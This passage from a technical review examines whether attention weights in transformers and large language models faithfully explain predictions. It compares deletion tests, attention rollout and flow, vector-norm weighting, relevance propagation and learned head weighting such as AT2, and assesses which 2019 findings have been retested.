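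But this payoff is unrelated to the prediction, so the result doesn't support using attention as an explanation. That would require a payoff that measures the model's output. For "a dull film", with the attention weights held fixed, one such payoff is the amount a set of words contributes to the total of −4.00. The word "a" adds nothing to any set, so the null-player condition requires it to get zero, but its attention weight is 0.14. The conclusion therefore holds for this payoff.

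Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that *attention flow* does give Shapley values for the tokens of a single layer. Attention flow treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes between layers and computes how much can flow through each token. Their proof computes the flow once for the whole network and defines the payoff of a set as the sum of its tokens' flows, so every token adds its own flow, as in the example of attention received. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) objects that recomputing the flow for each set would make a token's effect depend on which others were already present, and the result might violate symmetry. It calls its own version of the correspondence trivial. Either way, the payoff is the flow rather than the model's prediction. Neely and colleagues found an average τ of only 0.17 between attention flow and the two SHAP methods, although all three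 can be described as Shapley methods.

### Removing the top words or keeping only them

One can test scores on the model instead of comparing them with other scores. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark that Jain and Wallace helped develop, proposes measures of faithfulness for this purpose. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for a text x, and let r be the words an explanation ranks highest.

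comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the predicted probability falls sharply when the highlighted words are removed, and a sufficiency score near zero, meaning that it barely changes when only those words are kept. For "a dull film", the probability of a negative review is 0.98. Removing "dull" lowers it to 0.65, so comprehensiveness is 0.33. Keeping only "dull" raises it to slightly above 0.99, so sufficiency is about −0.02. Serrano and Smith's erasure tests are similar, but they remove hidden states after the encoder has read the whole text.

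Like leave-one-out, comprehensiveness is unreliable when a review repeats the same evidence. If a review contains both "awful" and "terrible" but r includes only "awful", removing r doesn't change the prediction, even if the model used both words. Sufficiency can favor words that produce the right output out of context. For example, "good" alone may be enough for a positive prediction, even if the model based its prediction for the full review on "surprisingly good after a poor start".

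The most serious problem, which Bastings and Filippova noted about deleting words, is that both tests give the model texts unlike any in its training. A 179-word review cut down to five scattered words is an extreme case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that rules out such texts. Importance scores must predict the effect of changing the input, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in training. By this definition, gradients fail because they describe changes far smaller than deleting a word, so they don't predict its effect, and ordinary deletion fails because it produces texts unlike those in training. The remedy is to train the model on texts with masked words, which only people who control the training can do.

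A gentler test removes words at random, with probabilities taken from the explanation. If a word's importance sᵢ lies between 0 and 1, the test keeps the word with probability sᵢ to measure sufficiency and removes it with probability sᵢ to measure comprehensiveness. Let Δ be the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after, and Δ₀ the distance when the whole input is blank. Then

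soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ_kept) / Δ₀

soft comprehensiveness = Δ_removed / Δ₀

Higher values are better on both measures. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that these measures favor explanations with large scores. On IMDb reviews with the language model Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while attention weights kept 17 words and reached 0.052. Random scores also beat every established method in the comparison, simply because they left more of the review in place.

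Huang and Chan's correction raises all the scores of a text to the same power, chosen so that their average equals a target such as 0.3. This preserves the ranking but makes every method keep the same expected share of words. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

### Where attention ranks in deletion tests

Huang and Chan compared nine methods, including random scores and their own method, which combines attention with gradients. They used attention from the last layer only. Across five data sets, attention ranked fourth on both corrected measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, in one of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the other model, it ranked sixth on sufficiency and seventh on comprehensiveness, below random scores.

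That seventh place depends on a single data set, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On BoolQ, all nine methods had soft comprehensiveness scores between 1.5 and 2.4 in that model. A score above 1 means that removing some of the text changed the output more than removing all of it, which suggests that the damaged inputs disrupted the model. Without BoolQ, attention would have come second. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, attention was the best of eight methods on sufficiency (0.619, with the next at 0.603) and second on comprehensiveness (0.416, behind 0.420 for Huang and Chan's own method).

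They also ran a conventional deletion test, removing words in steps of 5% from the top of each ranking and recording how often the prediction flipped. The table gives the area under the curve for six of the methods, where higher is better.

| Method | Llama 8B: IMDb | Llama 8B: BoolQ | Mistral 7B: IMDb | Mistral 7B: BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.257 | 0.239 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.296 | 0.197 | 0.304 |
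| Integrated Gradients | 0.169 | 0.285 | 0.173 | 0.281 |
| Plain gradients | 0.168 | 0.296 | 0.190 | 0.306 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.258 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.229 | 0.189 | 0.234 |

On film reviews, attention does much better than the gradient methods, some of which do no better than random scores. On BoolQ, the gradient methods lead, and in Llama attention is barely better than random. Vashishth and colleagues' view that attention explains more when a question determines what to look for might lead one to expect the reverse. However, their argument about single texts did not extend to self-attention.

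Other evaluations also find that the ranking depends on the details of the test. *ICE* (2026) compared attention with gradients in seven language models and six languages. In French, attention scored 59.6% for faithfulness on the model LFM2, while gradients scored 73.4%. In German, attention scored 82.7% on the model Qwen, while gradients scored 80.4%. In every language, the results also depended on how the test removed words. Some recent comparisons leave attention out. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests its own scores on six models against five other methods, none of which uses attention weights as its scores.

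Attention and deletion can also give different results when used to compare two models. *Surrogate Fidelity* tested whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. The models' average attention agreed closely, with r² from 0.75 to 0.98, but the effects of removing tokens agreed much less. Two models can therefore have a small JSD between their attention distributions and still rely on different words.

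### Planting the evidence

When ground truth is missing, a test can create it. Amini and Kosseim did this in a simple way, with artificial texts that contain one informative word among copies of "something". *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2026; first submitted in October 2025) does it with pretrained language models and readable text.

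They gave a model a passage that contradicts what it had learned in training. Asked where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, the model answers "Newport" from memory. The passage places the headquarters in Ankara. If the model now answers "Ankara", it must have taken this from the passage, so a good explanation should rank the token "Ankara" near the top. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank over a set D of such cases:

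MRR = (1/|D|) Σ 1/rank(answer token)

In mean reciprocal rank (MRR), a token in first place counts 1, in second place ½ and in tenth place 0.1. Sun and colleagues tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters on four data sets. For attention, they used the head in the last layer that contributed most to the answer. With one contradicting passage, attention had a mean MRR of 0.147, the worst of four methods. Integrated Gradients had a median of 0.310, and removing tokens one at a time had 0.175. With two passages that gave different false answers, attention averaged 0.162 and Integrated Gradients 0.436.

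The best method in both settings also uses attention weights. Sun and colleagues' MechLight searches all layers for the head that most favors the given answer over its rival, then displays that head's attention. It had a median MRR of 0.345 with one passage and a mean of 0.526 with two. Attention weights ranked both first and last, depending on which head supplied them, so it makes little sense to judge "attention" as a single method for these models.

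MechLight's lead needs some qualification, because choosing a head requires already knowing the two candidate answers and which one the model gave. This matters most in another of Sun and colleagues' tests, of whether an explanation shows that the model used the passage instead of its memory. MechLight picks a head that promotes the passage's answer when the model used the passage, and a head that promotes the remembered answer when it used its memory, so part of the difference it finds comes from how the heads were chosen. This matters less when the task is to locate the answer token.

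All four methods got worse as passages got longer. With two long passages, both attention methods favored the earlier one and the other two favored the later one, regardless of which passage the answer came from. In a sample of failures, the top-ranked tokens were often punctuation, words such as "The", words from the question, or names close to the answer.

The test itself may cause some of these failures. To answer "Ankara", the model also has to recognize that the passage is about Newport County and its headquarters, so an explanation that ranks "headquarters" first may be faithful and still lose at least half its score. The method also needs a short answer that occurs in the text and contradicts the model's memory. In a film review, many words each contribute a little to the verdict, so nobody can insert such clear-cut evidence without turning the review into a different kind of text.

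## Whether the findings hold for transformers and large language models

In Sun and colleagues' tests, attention weights ranked first or last depending on which head they came from. This problem didn't arise with the BiLSTM classifiers of 2019, which had a single attention layer. A language model has many attention distributions, and information can bypass them by several routes, so the 2019 results don't necessarily apply to it.

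### Which weights would be the explanation?

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives the example of a model with 1,152 heads (32 layers of 36). If such a model reads 1,000 tokens from left to right, each head produces 500,500 weights, because the first token attends to one position, the second to two, and so on. The total is about 577 million. About 1.15 million of these are for the last position, where the model predicts the next token. The others affect that prediction only through the hidden states of earlier positions.

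From a transformer's second layer on, an attention weight on the position of "dull" applies to a vector that mixes information from "dull" and other words, as it did in the BiLSTM. But in a transformer, attention itself does the mixing, so each layer makes it less clear which words the next layer's weights refer to.

Residual connections can also carry a token's information through all the layers at its own position, and attention weights don't measure this flow. After each attention step, a feed-forward network processes each position separately and adds its output to the vector there. This can change the token's information in ways that attention weights don't measure either.

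Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, examined how information from different words mixes across the layers of a small transformer with six layers of eight heads. They trained it to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key" and ignore "cabinets". It was right 96% of the time, so it had evidently learned to find the right word. But in the examples they plotted, its attention weights above the third layer were almost uniform, so a heatmap of those layers would give a reader little information about which word it used.

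### Attention sinks and short vectors

A likely reason for attention sinks is that a head's softmax weights must sum to 1, even when the text contains nothing useful to that head. The weight must still go somewhere, and it does the least harm on a token whose vector adds almost nothing to the output.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, tested this idea on BERT. They wrote a head's output as

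y = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and f(xⱼ) is what that position would contribute if its attention weight were 1. They measured each contribution by the length of the weighted vector, ‖αf(x)‖, instead of by the attention weight α alone.

Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its attention on a separator whose vector has length 0.1, and the remaining 0.1 on "dull", whose vector has length 4. The separator contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and "dull" contributes 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. So "dull" contributes more than four times as much to the output, even though a heatmap shows nine times as much attention on the separator.

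Kobayashi and colleagues tested BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and confirmed Clark and colleagues' finding that separators receive very large attention weights, but the separators' weighted vectors were small. The rank correlation between a separator's weight and the length of its vector before weighting was −0.69, so the two tend to cancel. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. Within an average head, vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around their mean. The weight therefore indicates the size of a contribution tolerably well for most words, but poorly for the separators that dominate many heatmaps.

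Kobayashi and colleagues also found that BERT tends to give common words shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A heatmap of attention weights therefore cannot show that BERT reduces the contribution of words such as "the".

Left-to-right language models have sinks too, usually at the first token. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured the average attention that tokens pay to the token a given distance back. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it fell from 0.0110 at a distance of 5 tokens to 0.0014 at 95, then jumped to about 0.040 at 100, because measurements at that distance could land on the first token. They saw similar jumps in GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B. These figures show that the sinks exist, but they don't include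 vector lengths, so they don't show whether the sinks contribute as little to the output as BERT's separators do.

### Does vector length fix the heatmap?

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer and matched each English word to the German word with either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector. They compared these matches with ones made by people, using the alignment error rate, a percentage where lower is better.

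| Method | Best layer, matched to the word being produced | Best layer, matched to the word just entered |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Length of weighted vector | 41.4 | 25.0 |

For comparison, two dedicated alignment programs scored 28.4 and 21.0. Using vector length improves the score by five or six points, while matching attention to the right English word improves it by more than sixteen. When the model has just received "a" and is about to produce "student", its early layers attend to "ein", the source of "a", and only later layers attend to "Schüler". A heatmap of an early layer that labels each row with the word being produced is therefore off by one word, and correcting the weights cannot fix this.

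A vector's length also doesn't reflect its direction. In the invented review "a dull film", the hidden states serve as f(x), and their lengths are 1, 3.16 and 1.41. Multiplying these by the attention weights gives "a" 6% of the total, "dull" 81% and "film" 13%. These shares are much closer to the true contributions of 0%, 94% and 6% than the raw weights of 14%, 63% and 23% are. But "a" still gets a share because its vector has some length, even though its direction has no effect on the output layer's result. Two long vectors can also point in opposite directions and cancel each other. The method describes what enters one head's output, which later layers may not use.

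### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema tried to trace the mixing back to the input tokens. For attention rollout, they averaged the heads in each layer into one matrix A, with a row for each position that attends. They then averaged A with the identity matrix I, in which each position attends only to itself, to represent the residual connection. Finally, they multiplied the results for all L layers:

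Â = ½A + ½I

rollout = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

For example, a two-layer model might read "dull film" from left to right. In layer 1, "film" puts 0.8 of its attention on "dull" and 0.2 on itself. In layer 2, it puts 0.1 on "dull" and 0.9 on itself. The last layer's heatmap therefore shows only 0.1 for "dull", even though the vector at "film" already contains much of the information from "dull". With the residual connection, the weights on "dull" and "film" become (0.4, 0.6) in layer 1 and (0.05, 0.95) in layer 2. Information from "dull" can arrive directly, with a share of 0.05, or through "film", with a share of 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. Rollout adds these shares and gives "dull" 0.43.

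Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities, so a route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The route through "film" therefore carries 0.4 instead of 0.38, and "dull" gets 0.45. Abnar and Zuidema calculate the maximum flow to each token separately, so the results need not sum to 1.

They compared all three versions with two importance scores on 2,000 sentences. One score was the change in the output after replacing a word with a placeholder, and the other was the input gradient. The table gives the average rank correlations.

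| Attention | Placeholder: layer 1 | Placeholder: layer 3 | Placeholder: layer 6 | Gradient: layer 1 | Gradient: layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

At the top layer, rollout and flow agree with the placeholder test far better than raw attention does. But the raw weights of layer 1 agree with it almost as well as rollout does after six layers. This is partly to be expected, because layer 1 is the only layer whose weights refer to single tokens. In this model, much of what rollout recovers is already visible in the first layer.

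The results for a pretrained model are far weaker. In DistilBERT trained to classify film reviews, no version had a correlation with gradients above 0.14 at any reported layer, and raw attention reached 0.12. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that their methods rest on many simplifying assumptions. Rollout gives the residual connection half the weight everywhere and ignores vector lengths and the feed-forward networks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore defines "influence" as only what the rollout calculation encodes, not how the hidden states evolve.

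*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also ignores which output is being explained. It gives the same map for why a classifier favored "positive" and why it didn't favor "negative". This matters for language models because the interesting question is often why the model chose one plausible next word over another.

Abnar and Zuidema warned that in left-to-right models, attention rollout and attention flow would both favor early tokens unless one corrected for the number of positions each token can attend to. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, adapted rollout to such models anyway. On SQuAD, a question-answering data set, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, while the rival method had 73.7. With images, rollout concentrated on the last two patches instead of the first ones, so even the direction of the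 bias is hard to predict. *AtMan* leaves attention flow out of its tests as too computationally demanding for large models. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation flow requires grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplies it by sixteen.

### Tracing relevance back from the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation instead starts from the output number to be explained, such as the score of a predicted word. It divides that number among the parts of the previous layer according to how much each contributed, and repeats this down to the input. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used the method to find the heads that matter most in translation, states the rule that total relevance stays the same at every layer.

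In a classifier with one attention layer, this gives each word's attention weight times its score. In a deeper model, these amounts would pass to the layer below. At a residual connection, the usual rule divides relevance between the connection and attention in proportion to what each contributed. If 3 units arrived through the connection and attention added 1, attention gets a quarter of the relevance, whereas rollout would give it half.

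Attention needs a special rule because a head's output is a product of weights and vectors. If the weights count as constants, all the relevance goes to the vectors. The explanation then covers what the head copied but not why it attended there. To cover both, some relevance has to pass through the softmax to the queries and keys. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, has rules for passing relevance through attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes an efficient version that needs only one backward pass, in which each input gets the relevance

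R(x) = x ⊙ ∇̃z

Here z is the output to be explained, ∇̃ is a gradient computed with altered rules at the nonlinear, attention and normalization steps, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The result is close to the product of gradient and input that Bastings and Filippova recommend. Like that product, it depends on the chosen output and can be negative.

The choice of rules can introduce errors. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers did not pass relevance through the feed-forward blocks. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing versions also lacked a way to attribute relevance to a token's position. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how LRP scores can disagree with the results of deleting inputs one at a time.

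Relevance propagation uses attention weights as one factor in a calculation that also includes the vectors, the residual connections and the feed-forward networks. Critics said an explanation would need roughly these components, so the method offers little support for treating attention weights alone as an explanation.

### Learning how much each head should count

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) still use attention weights to explain predictions, but they learn which heads to rely on. When asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal, the language model Phi-3.5-mini answered 21 yards, then listed all three of his kicks. While it wrote the list, one head in layer 19 attended to "27", "21" and "25", the distances in the article. Heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to seemingly unrelated words.

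Their method, AT2, gives each head h in each layer ℓ a coefficient θ. The score of a source s, which can be a token or a sentence, is

score(s) = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh · a_ℓh(s)

where a_ℓh(s) is the attention that the head pays to s, averaged over the tokens of the statement to be explained. To learn the coefficients, they take a text, hide each source with probability one half, and record how probable the model's original statement still is. They do this 32 times for each of 2,000 texts and adjust θ so that the scores of the sources left visible predict these probabilities. New texts then need no deletions at all.

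"Learning to Attribute with Attention" tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and questions about documents. It also tested AT2 on a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, tracing the model's answers back to its written reasoning. One measure was how far the log-probability of a generated statement fell after removing the five top-ranked sources. Another was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of randomly deleting sources.

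AT2 beat plain gradients and the average attention of all heads. It performed about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each text, which needs at least 32 runs of the language model to reach similar quality. Once trained, AT2 explains a text in less than half the time of one run. Training takes about 64,000 runs, so AT2 needs less computation overall than the separate linear models after roughly 2,000 explanations. Coefficients learned on general instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

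For Phi-3.5-mini, average attention did badly and AT2 did well, although both use the same attention weights. So the weights contain information about what the model relied on, but the usual heatmap doesn't show it clearly. Jain and Wallace's objection to showing raw weights still holds, because the evidence that AT2 is faithful comes from the deletions used to train and test it.

AT2 replaces each word's score with a single number per head, the same for every word and every text, so it can't distinguish a sink from a meaningful word within one head. This may have mattered little in these tests, which scored only tokens in the supplied documents or the model's reasoning, not the special token that usually opens a prompt. Because training hides about half of all tokens at random, the coefficients also reflect how the model behaves on garbled text, though Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that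 the coefficients worked for whole sentences too.

AT2 also helped models answer questions on HotpotQA, where each question requires two relevant passages out of several. Removing the passages with low AT2 scores improved the models' answers, and it helped more than removing passages by average attention.

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images, using every head's attention to an image region as input. It trains on cases the model answered correctly, so it is unclear how well the scores work on wrong answers, when a user would most want an explanation.

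### Where a head reads and what it copies

Researchers who look for circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task, treat an attention head as two mechanisms. Queries and keys determine where the head reads, which is all that a heatmap of attention weights shows. The value and output matrices determine what the head writes at the current position.

When a model answers the question about Newport County's headquarters, a head at the last position might attend to "Ankara". The head could copy the name into the answer, add only the information that the answer is a city, or even make "Ankara" less likely. The heatmap would be the same in all three cases.

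The heatmap also doesn't show why the head attended to "Ankara". That depends on the score before the softmax, which is the dot product of a query and a key. Because of the residual connection, the query and key are each computed from a sum of earlier components' outputs. If we hold normalization fixed, the score is therefore a sum of terms, one for each pair of components. Suppose the query has a part meaning "looking for a place", the key has a part meaning "this is a place", and each also has a remainder. If the dot product of the two place-related parts contributes 3 to a total score of 4, those parts seem to explain most of the attention.

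But the softmax depends only on differences between scores. If "Newport" also gets 3 from the same pair, that pair cannot explain why the head attended more to "Ankara", and the cause must lie in the remaining 1 of the score for "Ankara". So an explanation of an attention weight has to specify which other tokens the head could have attended to instead.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes an experiment that separates these roles. Setting a head's output to zero removes the content it passes on, but it may also change where later heads attend. To prevent that, the study first runs the model normally and records all attention weights, then removes the head and forces the later heads to use the recorded weights. Any remaining effect must have come through the content that the heads pass on. Removing the heads gave similar results with and without the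 recorded weights, so these heads evidently didn't work mainly by redirecting later attention.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of a model's output among all its components by scoring each attention head and feed-forward block. At every training step, the method picks a random number k, largely preserves the k highest-scoring components, and moves the others toward the values they would have on a different input. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original output as well as possible. A variant ranks the connections between components, which helps identify the earlier parts of the model that a head depends on.

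On a circuit-finding benchmark with four models of up to 8 billion parameters, this method significantly outperformed all the alternatives tested, including AttnLRP and replacing one component at a time. The methods' rankings differed mostly on the feed-forward blocks, which have no attention weights to display. However, the method's explanations are global, meaning they rank components for a whole task, such as addition, and don't show which words led to a particular answer.

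### Pushing attention toward chosen tokens

None of these methods directly tests whether a language model behaves differently when its attention shifts. Dangal and Shakya tried to test this in July 2026. They suspected that function tokens (articles, common prepositions and punctuation marks) relay information across a sentence. They found some support for this in OPT-1.3B, where replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of 21 distances. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no such pattern.

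If function tokens work as relays, more attention to them might help. To test this, Dangal and Shakya added a number δ, up to 2, to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. With δ = 2, the average attention at function tokens rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT (a relative increase of 16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B (a relative increase of 24%). The table gives the effects in percentage points, with positive numbers for improvements.

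| Model | Random seeds | Largest improvement | Largest harm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | +0.33, not significant | none reported | no effect |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | none significant | none reported | no effect |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | +2.82 at 15 tokens | −1.53 at 40 tokens | about zero |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | none reported | −5.03 at 10 tokens | harm |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not cause it, and that function tokens matter because of what the model has computed in their hidden states. This would extend Jain and Wallace's doubts to language models, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion.

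The most serious problem is that the outcome measure is unclear. Dangal and Shakya call these results changes in "degradation", but the only degradation they define as a percentage is the decline of attention with distance. If the table reports that decline, the experiment measured attention again and didn't test the models' predictions.

The size of the shift is also puzzling. Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its attention by e², or about 7.4, relative to tokens without the bonus. In a single head, a bonus that large would raise the attention to function tokens by as little as 24% only if they already had about 78% of it. The starting values of 0.0113 and 0.0112 almost equal the averages the paper reports for *all* tokens five positions back. The check may therefore have included other tokens, in which case the real shift toward function tokens was larger.

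Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that they checked the shift only at a distance of 5, so sinks may have absorbed it farther away. They also call the LLaMA-3.2-3B result preliminary. The largest harm occurred with the smallest bonus, δ = 0.1, which multiplies relative attention by only 1.1, so noise is a plausible cause.

A separate experiment tested whether models whose attention declines faster are worse at retrieving facts. Each text contained four invented facts, and the model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three.

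| Model | Decline in attention from 5 to 80 tokens | Success at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

OPT's attention declines less than LLaMA's and its retrieval is better, as one would predict if the decline mattered. Yet Dangal and Shakya cite this difference as their best evidence that the decline doesn't predict retrieval. Three models can't establish a relationship, particularly when GPT-2 is a tenth the size of the others, but these results don't refute one either. Within LLaMA and OPT, retrieval success did rise with distance while attention fell, but as Dangal and Shakya note, changing the distance also changed the spacing of the facts.

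They also inserted commas at likely clause boundaries. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, this lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.007, while inserting random words lowered it by 0.029. They take this to show that a new token helps because it adds a hidden state, which extra attention to an old token does not. But the commas did not improve GPT-2's prediction here and only did less harm than random words. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the commas did improve the correct word's rank.

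Based on their results, Dangal and Shakya warn that some systems may lose information the model still needs when they save memory by discarding tokens that have received little attention. Their experiment doesn't prove this, but the concern is reasonable because Kobayashi and colleagues had already shown in BERT that a token's attention weight doesn't always match how much it contributes.

### Which 2019 findings have been retested?

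Researchers have retested some of the original findings on transformers, but fewer on models that generate text.

| Finding from 2019 | Later test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and gradients rank words differently | Abnar and Zuidema, and Neely and colleagues, on DistilBERT | Confirmed, though gradient-based methods also disagree with each other |
| The most attended item is often not the one that matters | Cohen-Wang and colleagues, on language models | Average attention predicts the effect of deletions well in some models and badly in others |
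| Mixing in the encoder makes weights hard to interpret | Abnar and Zuidema, on a six-layer transformer | Similar problem in the upper layers |
| Shuffling the weights often leaves the prediction unchanged | Vashishth and colleagues, on BERT | Not confirmed, since accuracy fell |
| Very different weights can give the same prediction | Brunner and colleagues' proof for transformer heads | Alternatives exist for long texts, but they may be very similar to the original weights |

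None of these tests is a clear counterpart to the two experiments at the center of the dispute, Jain and Wallace's adversarial search and Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary. Anyone who cites the 2019 papers as proof that a language model's attention can be replaced at will is assuming that the result carries over.

Alternative attention weights that preserve the prediction could be harder or easier to find in a large language model than in the models Jain and Wallace tested. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so preserving its full prediction restricts the weights far more than in a two-class model. But it also has hundreds of heads and a residual connection around each layer, so other components might compensate for a change in any one head. A fair repetition of Jain and Wallace's search would also have to discount shifts of attention between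 vectors that are close to zero.
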